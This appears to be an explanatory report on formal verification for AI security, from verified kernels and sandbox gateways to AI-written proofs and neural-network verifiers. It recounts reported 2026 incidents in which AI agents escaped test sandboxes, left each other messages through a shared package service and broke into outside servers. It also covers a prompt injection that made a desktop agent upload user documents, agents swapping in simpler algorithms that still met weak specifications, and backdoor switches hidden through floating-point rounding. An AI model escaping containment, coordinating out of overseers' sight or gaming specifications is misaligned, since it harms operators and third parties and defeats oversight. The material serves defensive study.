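| Code that passes messages between components | Generated with a proof, but only for one type of connection |
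| Mission manager, encryption and ground communication | Written in Ivory, a type-safe language that protects against crashes but not against wrong behaviour |
| Network component | Ordinary C |
| Camera and WiFi | Standard Linux, which the engineers expected to have flaws |

The network component could stay unverified because the traffic it handles is encrypted. An attacker who took over the component could alter or add packets, but forged commands would fail authentication.

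In February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them root access (full control) to the camera's Linux system. The attackers compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls. From the camera's virtual machine, they could at worst send false data to the mission manager, which checks the data it receives.

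### What the flight test leaves open

Between the two attacks, the engineers divided up the software, rewrote parts of it in a safer language and put a verified kernel underneath, so the comparison can't show how much the proofs contributed. An unverified kernel with the same partitions might have survived the same attack. The kernel proof matters mainly for attacks that these hackers didn't think of, and a flight test can't measure that benefit.

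The tests also had limits, which the article states. The quadcopter's design assumed strong cryptography and excluded radio jamming. The argument that the layout of the components made the whole aircraft secure was informal, because nobody had combined the theorems into a single theorem about the complete system.

AI developers would also have trouble copying the design, which works for properties that the layout of the components can enforce. According to the article, the benefits shrink if the layout changes while the system runs or if security depends on many large trusted components. A helicopter's mission computer has a fixed set of programs, whereas a company that runs agents may create and delete thousands of sandboxes a day and keep adding tools.

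### Which proofs would have stopped the 2026 escapes?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had got onto the internet during security tests and broken into other companies' servers. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens finds both companies' explanations plausible but says outsiders can't fully verify them.

According to OpenAI's more detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on difficult hacking exercises in sandboxes without internet access. They could reach an internal service that downloads software packages from the internet and stores them, and they exploited flaws in it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

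| Fault | What engineers would have to verify | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed network service | The package service, or a gateway between it and the internet | Whatever a client requests, it contacts only approved package sources |
| Missing authorisation check | All code in the service that handles requests | No operation succeeds unless the caller already has the right to perform it |
| Unpatched kernel | The kernel or hypervisor | Programs can change only what the access policy lets them change |
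| Misconfigured connection | The network configuration, not the code | No chain of permitted connections leads from the test environment to the internet |

A proof that the sandbox let agents contact only the package service would not have helped, because the agents got out through that service. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that it was their only permitted route to the network. OpenAI would have needed a proof about the service itself, which is a third-party product.

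A small verified gateway between the service and the internet would be more practical. It would play the same role as the quadcopter's crypto component, and the package service could then remain untrusted, like the camera's Linux. OpenAI has a similar aim for its new network controls, which it says should ensure that one compromised workload or supporting service can't by itself give unauthorised access to the internet. An even simpler design would copy the approved packages into a read-only store in advance and remove the internet connection, so nobody would have to prove anything about outgoing requests.

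Agents in separate sandboxes also used the package service to leave each other messages and share what they had discovered, which a read-only store would also have prevented. Willison (2026) quotes Green's warning that instructions could spread between agents in the same way through email or shared documents, like a computer worm. Proving each sandbox secure on its own wouldn't prevent this kind of communication. The specification would have to require that one agent's actions can't affect what another agent sees, and cover the shared service as well as the sandboxes.

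**Authorisation.** The agents also obtained administrator rights in the package service through a flaw in how it handled access credentials. seL4 has a theorem called authority confinement that rules out this kind of fault by showing that no program can gain more access than the policy allows. A similar theorem for the package service would have to cover every operation, including rarely used ones such as renewing a credential, because one operation that skips the check is enough to let an attacker gain extra access.

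Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Within its assumptions, an integrity proof like seL4's rules out flaws that let a program take control of the kernel. Linux has no such proof. Installing the patch would have been far less work than verifying anything, but a proof would rule out such flaws even when an administrator is slow to install patches.

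**The connection.** Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic blamed its incidents on human error involving an evaluation partner. That points to a mistake in the set-up, and verified code can't correct a wrong setting. A tool could check the settings themselves, if it follows connections from one machine to the next:

```
allowed:      sandbox -> package service
allowed:      package service -> internet
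consequence:  sandbox -> package service -> internet
```

OpenAI had set up both connections on purpose, so a checker would have reported the path but not flagged it as an error. The engineers would then have had to explain why the package service could be trusted to block everything except downloads.

### Faults that a code proof would not have caught

The agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access exposed on the public internet. Even a fully verified Hugging Face server would have accepted them, as it would a stolen password. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests had created fake online personas to gain access to real people and companies. These agents exploited people's trust, which no proof about software covers.

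OpenAI also missed warnings. One of its teams saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage didn't know what this meant. For these tests, the company hadn't switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

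Some of the most effective measures did not involve proofs. When OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same exercises, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This took little work, but a company that runs enough agents may still see a rare failure, whereas a proof about the gateway would hold for any number of agents.

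Sometimes the rule a system enforces is itself wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop agent that could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file made the agent upload a user's documents to that address, but into an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, so a proof that the agent contacted only approved addresses would have been valid but would not have prevented the upload. Anthropic now also checks that each request uses the session's own credentials.

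### The weakest part

Suppose an attacker can reach five services, and breaking into any one of them is enough. Four are well tested and each has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The fifth is a newly written proxy, with a chance of 60%. If the flaws are independent, multiplying the chances that each service is sound gives the chance that all five are, and the rest is the risk:

```
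no proofs:                  1 - 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4  =  about 74%
four tested services proved: 1 - 0.4                         =  60%
only the proxy proved:       1 - 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9       =  about 34%
```

Verifying the proxy alone reduces the risk almost three times as much as verifying the other four services. This calculation counts a verified service as having no risk, which is optimistic because proofs depend on assumptions about compilers, hardware and specifications.

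The independence assumption is doubtful, because services often share software. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Paulos Yibelo found it by attacking a sandbox sold by Vercel, which confirmed the flaw. According to Yibelo, a program inside any virtual machine could use it to take over the host computer. Most of the cloud runs on KVM, so sandboxes from different suppliers could all fail at once. Cybernews found no confirmed attacks, and Yibelo had not yet published the technical details.

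If flaws are not assumed to be independent, the overall risk could range from 60%, if the tested services have flaws only when the proxy does, to 100%, if no two services ever have flaws together. Verifying the four tested services leaves a risk of 60% in every case, while verifying the proxy leaves between 10% and 40%. Starting with the proxy is therefore better however the flaws are related, provided that a break-in does equal damage everywhere and the estimates are roughly right.

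Shared flaws matter more when an attacker has to get through several layers in turn. Two layers with a 10% risk each leave a combined risk of 1% only if they fail independently. If both depend on KVM and a flaw there defeats both, the combined risk could be close to 10%.

In practice, nobody knows these percentages, so engineers must judge which part is weakest. Anthropic says it is usually the part a company built itself. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software held up, but a proxy Anthropic had built failed. That record doesn't show that standard software is safe against stronger attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who had GPT 5.6-Cyber try to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough for the tester to conclude that such machines have too much attack surface to contain it.

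TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, blames poorly configured sandboxes and recommends a public scoring scheme. The scheme rates the strength of a sandbox on seven layers, such as files, network and credentials. A score of 0 means no enforcement, 1 means the program can ignore the restriction, and 3 means the kernel enforces it irreversibly. A buyer should look at the lowest score, not the average, because a sandbox with excellent file protection is still open to attack over the network if agents can ignore its network rule.

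### Verified isolation in commercial use

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now sells computing time on machines that use partly verified software to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* reports that these machines include this software, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS calls the world's first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The word "cloud" matters because seL4, a formally verified kernel, was already running Linux in a virtual machine on Boeing's helicopter in 2017.

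In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, an article on Amazon's research site, Parno (2026) makes the narrower claim that Verus is used to prove "key components" of the engine. Customers therefore need to know which components the proofs cover and what the proofs assume about the rest. The guarantee concerns isolation between virtual machines, so it would address flaws like the one in KVM, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving through a service that their sandboxes were allowed to contact.

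Another AWS product, Nitro Sandboxes, gives each workload its own small virtual machine with a separate kernel. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists trade-offs including no direct access to GPUs and a limit of five sandboxes per virtual processor. An agent's commands could run inside the sandboxes, but the model would normally run elsewhere. The sandboxes are built on Firecracker, AWS's software for small virtual machines, and their similar name doesn't mean that the Isolation Engine's proofs apply to them.

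BlueRock offers NOVA, a small open-source hypervisor, for shared AI servers. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that NOVA can now use the IOMMU on AMD machines to stop a device assigned to one virtual machine from reading another's memory. BlueRock keeps the formal specification and proofs on a separate branch of the project, so users need to check that the specification and proofs match the version they run. The project is still experimental.

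### Where a partial proof pays off

Verifying the weakest part first is good advice only if that part is small enough to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from limited data, that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the amount of code. Taking seL4 as the reference, with about 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, this gives:

```
effort in person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)²
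```

| Software | Lines of code | Estimated proof effort (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| A small gateway | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 500 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 4,500 |

The gateway is a hypothetical example. The estimates are based on a single project in which people wrote the proofs, and they exclude the work of writing a specification, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Even if AI cut the effort of proof by a factor of ten, KVM would still need an estimated 450 person-years. Moving the security-critical work into a small component, as the HACMS engineers did with encryption, can save far more effort than a better proof tool.

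Every attack that the verified part is meant to stop must also pass through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and Anderson required it of reference monitors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to read a folder's settings before asking users whether they trusted the folder, and researchers reported three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had answered. A proof that the program handled the answer correctly would not have prevented them. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the answer.

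Finally, someone has to check the configuration. The helicopter's design fits in a simple diagram, but a running system of that size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and one wrong entry could connect Linux to the flight computer. The seL4 team's tool therefore generates the access rights together with a proof that they match the diagram.

AWS has used formal methods to check its customers' rules for networks, permissions and storage. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes that work as a precedent for OpenShell's policy prover and argues that reviewing permissions by hand fails at the scale of AI agents. Anthropic's figures support this, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A long-running agent may also need new permissions partway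 through a task. Each new permission changes the configuration, so the check has to run again before the agent can use it.

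## Can AI systems write the specifications and the proofs?

The estimate of 4,500 person-years for verifying KVM is based on people writing the proof. AI systems now write proofs much faster than people. They can write specifications too, but a proof checker can't check whether a specification describes what the user wants.

### Why proof writing suits AI

Language models often produce arguments that sound right but aren't. These do little harm in proof writing because the checker rejects them, soundness bugs aside. A model can fail a hundred times and still succeed on the next attempt. After each failure, a proof assistant such as Lean shows where the proof broke down, and the model can use that information when it tries again. Long proofs are also less of a problem for a checker than for a human referee. Hindustan Times reports that Lean's developers had run Alpöge's enormous proof of the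 Riemann Hypothesis through their checker by the day after he announced it.

Developers can also use the checker's verdict to train models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) studies this approach by training open-source models in Dafny. According to Tan, models struggle with verification partly because they have few examples to learn from. Training on verdicts helps because nobody has to write an example solution for each task. But the model is rewarded for satisfying whatever specification it receives, even one that a useless program could satisfy.

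In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert is very surprised by how well Claude Code handled interactive proofs. Claude Code completed many complex steps by itself, but the expert still had to act as its project manager.

### From single functions to whole projects

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, a collection of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, an AI model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Lean was harder partly because the model had to write more of the proof itself instead of leaving it to a solver. The problems also differed between languages, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the language.

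The Lean figure is out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested models on 423 of the Lean specifications. Without extended reasoning, newer closed models from US companies did about as well as their predecessors. Results improved greatly when a model worked as an agent, searching Lean's mathematics library and revising its proof after each failure. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the problems this way, with up to 50 calls to the model per problem. The 423 specifications are only part of the original Lean collection, so the rise from 27% isn't an exact measure of progress.

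CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems, also tests whether a model can write the specification. From an English description, the model writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. CLEVER tested earlier models with a ten-minute limit, and the best result was one problem solved out of 161.

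In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to three agents, the best of which solved 59 under the original rules. But the agents reported that many of the references were wrong. When Sosso and colleagues instead accepted any specification that was a reasonable reading of the English, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 151 of the 157 solvable problems (96.2%), GPT-5.4 on 90.4% and Kimi K2.5 on 75.2%. Two of the four impossible problems depended on open questions in mathematics, including the Collatz conjecture.

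Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) translated parts of 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent wrote code that met every specification in 27 projects. No agent completed ten of the projects, even when given working code and asked only to prove it correct. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first proving general facts that many proofs could share. On the harder projects, they also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs in other modules. The seL4 team had the same difficulty with invariants that every kernel operation had to preserve.

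With a person to guide them, agents have completed large projects. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that agents working through a standard algorithms textbook in F* produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, overseen mainly by one researcher. By comparison, the formal proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem, which people completed in 2012, took six years and about 150,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Agents have gone further in mathematics. Anthropic reports that its own model, Claude, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean over eleven days, using 29,511 smaller theorems. People commented on priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

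### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

The largest test on widely used software comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic is reporting on its own model, and both companies benefit from a good result.

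The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes a block of bytes to the library, for example by asking an image decoder to open the bytes as a picture. The fuzzer watches for crashes, so the test already implies a rule, which is that no input should make the program crash. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved them for 239 entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which in outline is:

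```
for every input of less than 64 MB:
  the compiled program exits normally, without a crash,
  a memory-safety error or a failed assertion
```

An assertion is a check in code that stops the program if something the programmer expects to be true is false.

This specification was a clever choice because the same short rule works for every library, without anyone having to define what a correct picture looks like or how an XML file should be read.

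Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. They are about RISC-V machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, as with the check on seL4's binary. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per entry point. The two proofs that connect seL4's C code to its abstract specification total 165,000 lines. People still have to trust Rocq, the specifications, and the models of the processor and of Linux.

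РБК-Украина reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which testers had missed for years. In one library, a counter could drop below its minimum during decompression and make the program write outside its permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, and fuzzers usually favour much smaller inputs, which run faster. Another bug depended on the order in which a program used its open files. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files. It repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

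Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make the method substantially cheaper.

The proofs cover only programs that run in a single thread and are statically linked, meaning that all their code is in one file, so an inference server that handles many users at once would not qualify. The model of Linux may differ from the real system, and a proof about RISC-V code doesn't cover the x86 or Arm version that most people run, where the compiler may have introduced a different bug. The entry points reach only some of each library's functions. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would still pass, because the rule covers only crashes.

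### A sorting function that returns nothing

The blank picture is an example of a weak specification. Sorting is a simpler one. Suppose a user asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the system writes this specification:

```
sort(xs) returns ys
  ensures: ys is in order, so that ys[i] <= ys[j] whenever i < j
```

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it.

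The obvious fix is to require the output to have the same elements as the input, but that requirement can be written in several ways. The table shows which outputs each version accepts for the input (3, 1, 3).

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same values | In order, each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| (0, 0, 0) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
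| (1, 3) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| (1, 1, 3) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| (1, 3, 3) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Requiring both the same length and the same values still isn't enough, because (1, 1, 3) passes both tests. The last version works because it allows only one output for each input. The smallest number must come first, appearing as many times as it does in the input, followed by the next smallest, and so on.

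Larger programs also need specifications for what must stay the same. Ye and colleagues illustrate their format with a bank program, in which one specification requires a new account to start with a balance of zero. That specification alone would allow a function to open the new account and empty all the others.

### How often are specifications wrong?

In CLEVER, 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed the findings and accepted them all. Of the 80, 48 had mistakes in how somebody had expressed an idea in Lean. A common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if":

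```
intended:  if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element
written:   the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element
```

No program can satisfy the second line when the list is empty, so the specification is impossible to meet.

The AI-written specifications did better. Claude got ten of 161 specifications wrong when it worked only from the English descriptions, mostly by leaving out a requirement. It got two wrong when it was also given guidelines and example inputs. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 made more mistakes. These counts depend on the agents' own judgement, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work for errors. The problems are short and come from a well-known collection published in 2021, so the models may have seen them in training.

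A successful proof is weak evidence that a specification is correct. Claude proved programs correct against 104 of the reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications were flawed. The proof stage exposed only about half of the flawed specifications and was most likely to miss those that required too little.

A better test is to have someone else write a specification from the same description and compare the two. CLEVER does this by asking for a proof of the following, where P and Q are the specifications, f is a program and x is an input:

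```
for all f:  (for all x: P(f, x))  if and only if  (for all x: Q(f, x))
```

In words, a program that meets either specification on every input must also meet the other. But if no program can meet either specification, the statement is true even if P is about sorting and Q is about prime numbers. Claude proved two equivalences that held only for this reason. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q separately on each input, or requiring an example program that provably meets each specification.

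Another weakness of comparison is that an English description may have more than one sensible reading. On 13 CLEVER problems, Claude's specifications and the reference were both defensible but never matched, usually because they treated unusual inputs differently. Asking Claude to list every reasonable reading rarely helped, as only 15 of 290 extra candidates matched a reference. An AI system that finds two readings would do better to ask the user which one they meant.

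Testers can also try a specification on particular inputs with right and wrong outputs, as in the sorting table. Software can automate this with random data, a method called property-based testing. An earlier project that used it on CLEVER flagged 18 specifications, 16 of them for requiring too little. That is far fewer than 80, but such tests are quick to run and catch mistakes before anybody starts a proof. Sosso and colleagues recommend combining them with an AI reviewer.

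In *Vero*, agents could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method is effective against specifications that are too strict, but it doesn't catch those that are too weak, because they are easy to meet and leave the agent nothing to disprove.

### When the specification misses the world

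Suppose a security team sorts alerts by their recorded times, using a function verified against the strongest specification in the table. An attacker breaks into a machine and sets its clock back by an hour. The function sorts the recorded times correctly, but the list shows the attack in the wrong place, and the team misunderstands what happened.

A proof rules out code that violates its specification, such as a function that puts the recorded times in the wrong order. Here the problem was in the specification, which covered the times in the alerts, while the team cared about when the events took place. No improvement to the proof would fix that. Somebody has to realise that clocks can be wrong and either protect them or stop relying on them.

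An AI system that knows how attackers tamper with clocks could point this out, but it can't prove that it has thought of everything, because events outside the computer have no formal definition for a checker to compare with the specification.

### If proofs become cheap

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that verification stayed rare because proofs were too expensive, and that AI removes this obstacle. Engineers would then focus on specifications and design, and verification would speed up development instead of slowing it down. He expects certifying software for aircraft or medical devices could take weeks instead of years. Teams would rebuild cryptography, databases, parsers and compilers with proofs that anyone could check and build on. His main evidence is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib that general-purpose AI agents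 verified without special training in proof. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, but he acknowledges that zlib has a clear public standard and is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a blog post about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours OpenAI took. The saving in money is harder to judge, because the 132,800 hours are hours of work, while the 17 hours may be elapsed time with many computers running at once.

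Repairing broken proofs is a good use of AI, because the specification already exists and the prover can check the repair. A proof can break even when nobody changes the program. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes routines for copying memory securely that he had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer confirm it. Ochem, chief product officer at the SPARK developer AdaCore, knew how to repair the proof but had put it off for years because it would take several days. He eventually gave the job to an AI agent.

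De Moura uses the same problem to argue for Lean, where proofs rely less on an automatic solver's search. But Lean proofs still need repair when the code changes, as the agents' work in *Vero* showed.

Most specifications leave out speed. Even the strongest sorting specification accepts a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, so a computer that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, the agents in *Vero* replaced algorithms that were hard to verify with simpler ones that met the same specifications. A model can game a specification that leaves something out, even though, as de Moura writes, a proof can't be gamed because it covers every input.

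De Moura also offers a good solution, which is to use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one and have the AI system prove that both give the same results. Lean's developers are doing this with zlib. Programs written in Lean may still run somewhat slower. De Moura compares Lean's performance to that of Haskell and OCaml, and says his team is working to close the remaining gap for software where speed is critical. Speed is critical for most inference software because AI chips are expensive and slower code needs more of them.

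**Stating the requirements.** Deciding what a program should do doesn't get easier when proofs take less work. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that software is much messier than mathematics, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. De Moura agrees that specifications are now the main work, and adds that for a voting system or an AI safety monitor, somebody has to decide whose idea of "correct" to use.

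Writing a specification can reveal design mistakes before any code exists. In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers working on a blockchain started using Rocq to describe a new rule about account balances when they had only a design document, and they found a mistake in the design within a few weeks. Their first proof covered only a model of the balance checks, so they later proved that the C++ function that performs the checks matches the model.

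AI systems are getting better at working out unwritten rules. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 by reviewing the code without being told the rules. On the nine bugs that no model remembered, they found zero, one and five respectively, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the existing code already followed these rules almost everywhere, which gave the models plenty of clues. By contrast, which files an agent may read and whom it may send them to depend on what its owner wants, and the owner may not have decided yet.

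## Can the model itself, or a whole AI system, be proved safe?

Proofs about permissions and sandboxes do not limit what the model itself can output. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of neural networks, and a few have proposed the far more ambitious goal of proving that an entire AI system will not do serious harm in the physical world. The work on networks has produced theorems, mostly about small image classifiers, while the proofs about the physical world are still mostly plans.

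### Robustness around one image

Nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a seven, so nobody can prove that a network recognises sevens. But researchers can ask for something narrower, that small changes to a particular picture never change the network's answer. They call this local robustness. For a network that gives every class a score and picks the highest, the property is:

```
for every image x:
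  if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel in x*,
  then score_c(x) > score_i(x) for every class i other than c
```

Here x* is the original image, c is the class that the network assigns to it, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Attackers can often make a network misclassify an image by making changes too small for a person to see. A proof of local robustness rules this out for one image, x*, and for changes of at most ε to each pixel.

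The property doesn't require c to be the right class, so a network that labels every image a seven satisfies it. It also covers only images close to x*, so proofs for a thousand test images establish nothing about the next picture from a camera unless that picture is nearly identical to one of them.

A tiny network shows how a verifier works. It has two inputs, a and b, and picks the first of two classes if the margin is positive:

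```
h1 = max(0, a + b)
h2 = max(0, a - b)
margin = h1 - h2
```

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. Then h1 lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h2 between 0.1 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the network is robust to these changes.

If the inputs may change by up to 0.2, the same calculation gives an h1 of at least 0.5 and an h2 of at most 0.7. The lower bound on the margin is then −0.2, which doesn't show whether the network is robust. The bound is too low because it combines values that can't occur together: h1 is lowest when a is 0.4, and h2 is highest when a is 0.8. A more precise verifier splits the problem into two cases. If a ≥ b, the margin is 2b, which is at least 0.2. Otherwise h2 is zero and the margin is a + b, which is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust.

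Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. Complete verifiers always reach an answer given enough time, but they can be very slow. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes return "unknown".

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two small networks with verification in mind. A complete verifier could prove robustness for 94.63% of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by a tenth of the range from black to white. It could do so for 44.73% of small colour photographs, even though each pixel could change by only 2 levels out of 255.

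*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested leading verifiers on a digit-reading network with about 4,800 hidden neurons and 166,000 weights. α,β-CROWN is one of the best verifiers, and its developers say it can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but large language models have hundreds of billions. Language models are also harder to verify because a limit on pixel changes has no good equivalent for text. Changing "not" to "now" alters one letter but can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

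### Rounding can break the proof

Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2<sup>24</sup> is 2<sup>24</sup> + 2. Adding 1 to 2<sup>24</sup> therefore gives 2<sup>24</sup> again:

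```
32-bit:  (2^24 + 1) - 2^24  =  0
64-bit:  (2^24 + 1) - 2^24  =  1
32-bit:  (2^24 - 2^24) + 1  =  1
```

The answer depends on the precision and on the order of the additions, and graphics processors often choose the order for speed.

Jia and Rinard showed that these small errors can invalidate a verifier's claims about an ordinary network:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just declared the network robust around it.
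2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They made random adjustments of less than a millionth to the pixels until the real software gave that different answer.

Jia and Rinard tried the attack on 32 images from each of the two datasets, using five implementations of the same arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Thirty-two of the successes were on one fast GPU method that makes larger rounding errors than the others. The images were right at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the results are weak evidence about networks with a comfortable margin. Jia and Rinard warn that requiring a larger margin gives no guarantee, because someone who supplies the network can scale up its rounding errors.

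Szász and colleagues made such an attack much more damaging. They hid a switch in a network, and the switch turns on harmful behaviour in only some computing environments. One switch computes 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>. If a verifier uses 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1 and the network appears normal. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 0 and the network's answers change. Its accuracy there fell from 98.11% to 0.11%.

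Three other switches responded to the order of additions. The table shows how often each one triggered in eight environments and how many of ten verifier set-ups failed to detect it.

| Switch | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
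| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest switch, a network running in PyTorch on a GPU gave wrong answers when it processed images one at a time and right answers when it processed ten together. No environment triggered the hardest switch, so that failure is theoretical for now. But some permitted order of additions does trigger it, so a verifier that is claimed to cover every case should have found the failure.

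The verifiers' theorems about the ideal network may all be true, but they don't apply to the network that runs. This matters to anyone who relies on a verifier to approve a model downloaded from a stranger, because the stranger can deliberately make the two networks differ.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect a solution to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. An AI server that rearranges its calculations depending on how many users are waiting would lose some speed if it had to keep a fixed order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one of several later attempts to certify the rounded calculation itself. Developers can also avoid the problem by designing the network to use whole-number arithmetic.

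### Correct training software, bad model

Engineers can also verify the software that trains and runs a network. Bugs in this software are hard to notice, because a network trained with slightly wrong calculations often still learns something.

In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a machine-learning system, in Lean. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the error. Certigrad estimates gradients by random sampling, and its developers proved that the estimates are correct on average. The theorem is about real numbers, but the program ran on floating-point numbers and used an unverified library for its matrix operations.

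*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses a single definition of a network in Lean to run it, verify it and prove theorems about it. The definition can use exact or limited-precision arithmetic, so users can state the rounding problem in the same system as the proof. TorchLean can also check the kind of certificates that CROWN-style verifiers produce, so, as in proof-carrying code, users needn't trust the program that calculated the bounds. Its proof about gradients covers only the types of network it supports, and calculations on NVIDIA chips go through code outside Lean.

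These theorems show that the software computes the function its developers intended, but not that the function is safe. Suppose a bank trains a network on past loan decisions in which staff rejected nearly everyone from one district. Verified software will calculate the gradients correctly, and the network will learn to reject new applicants from that district too.

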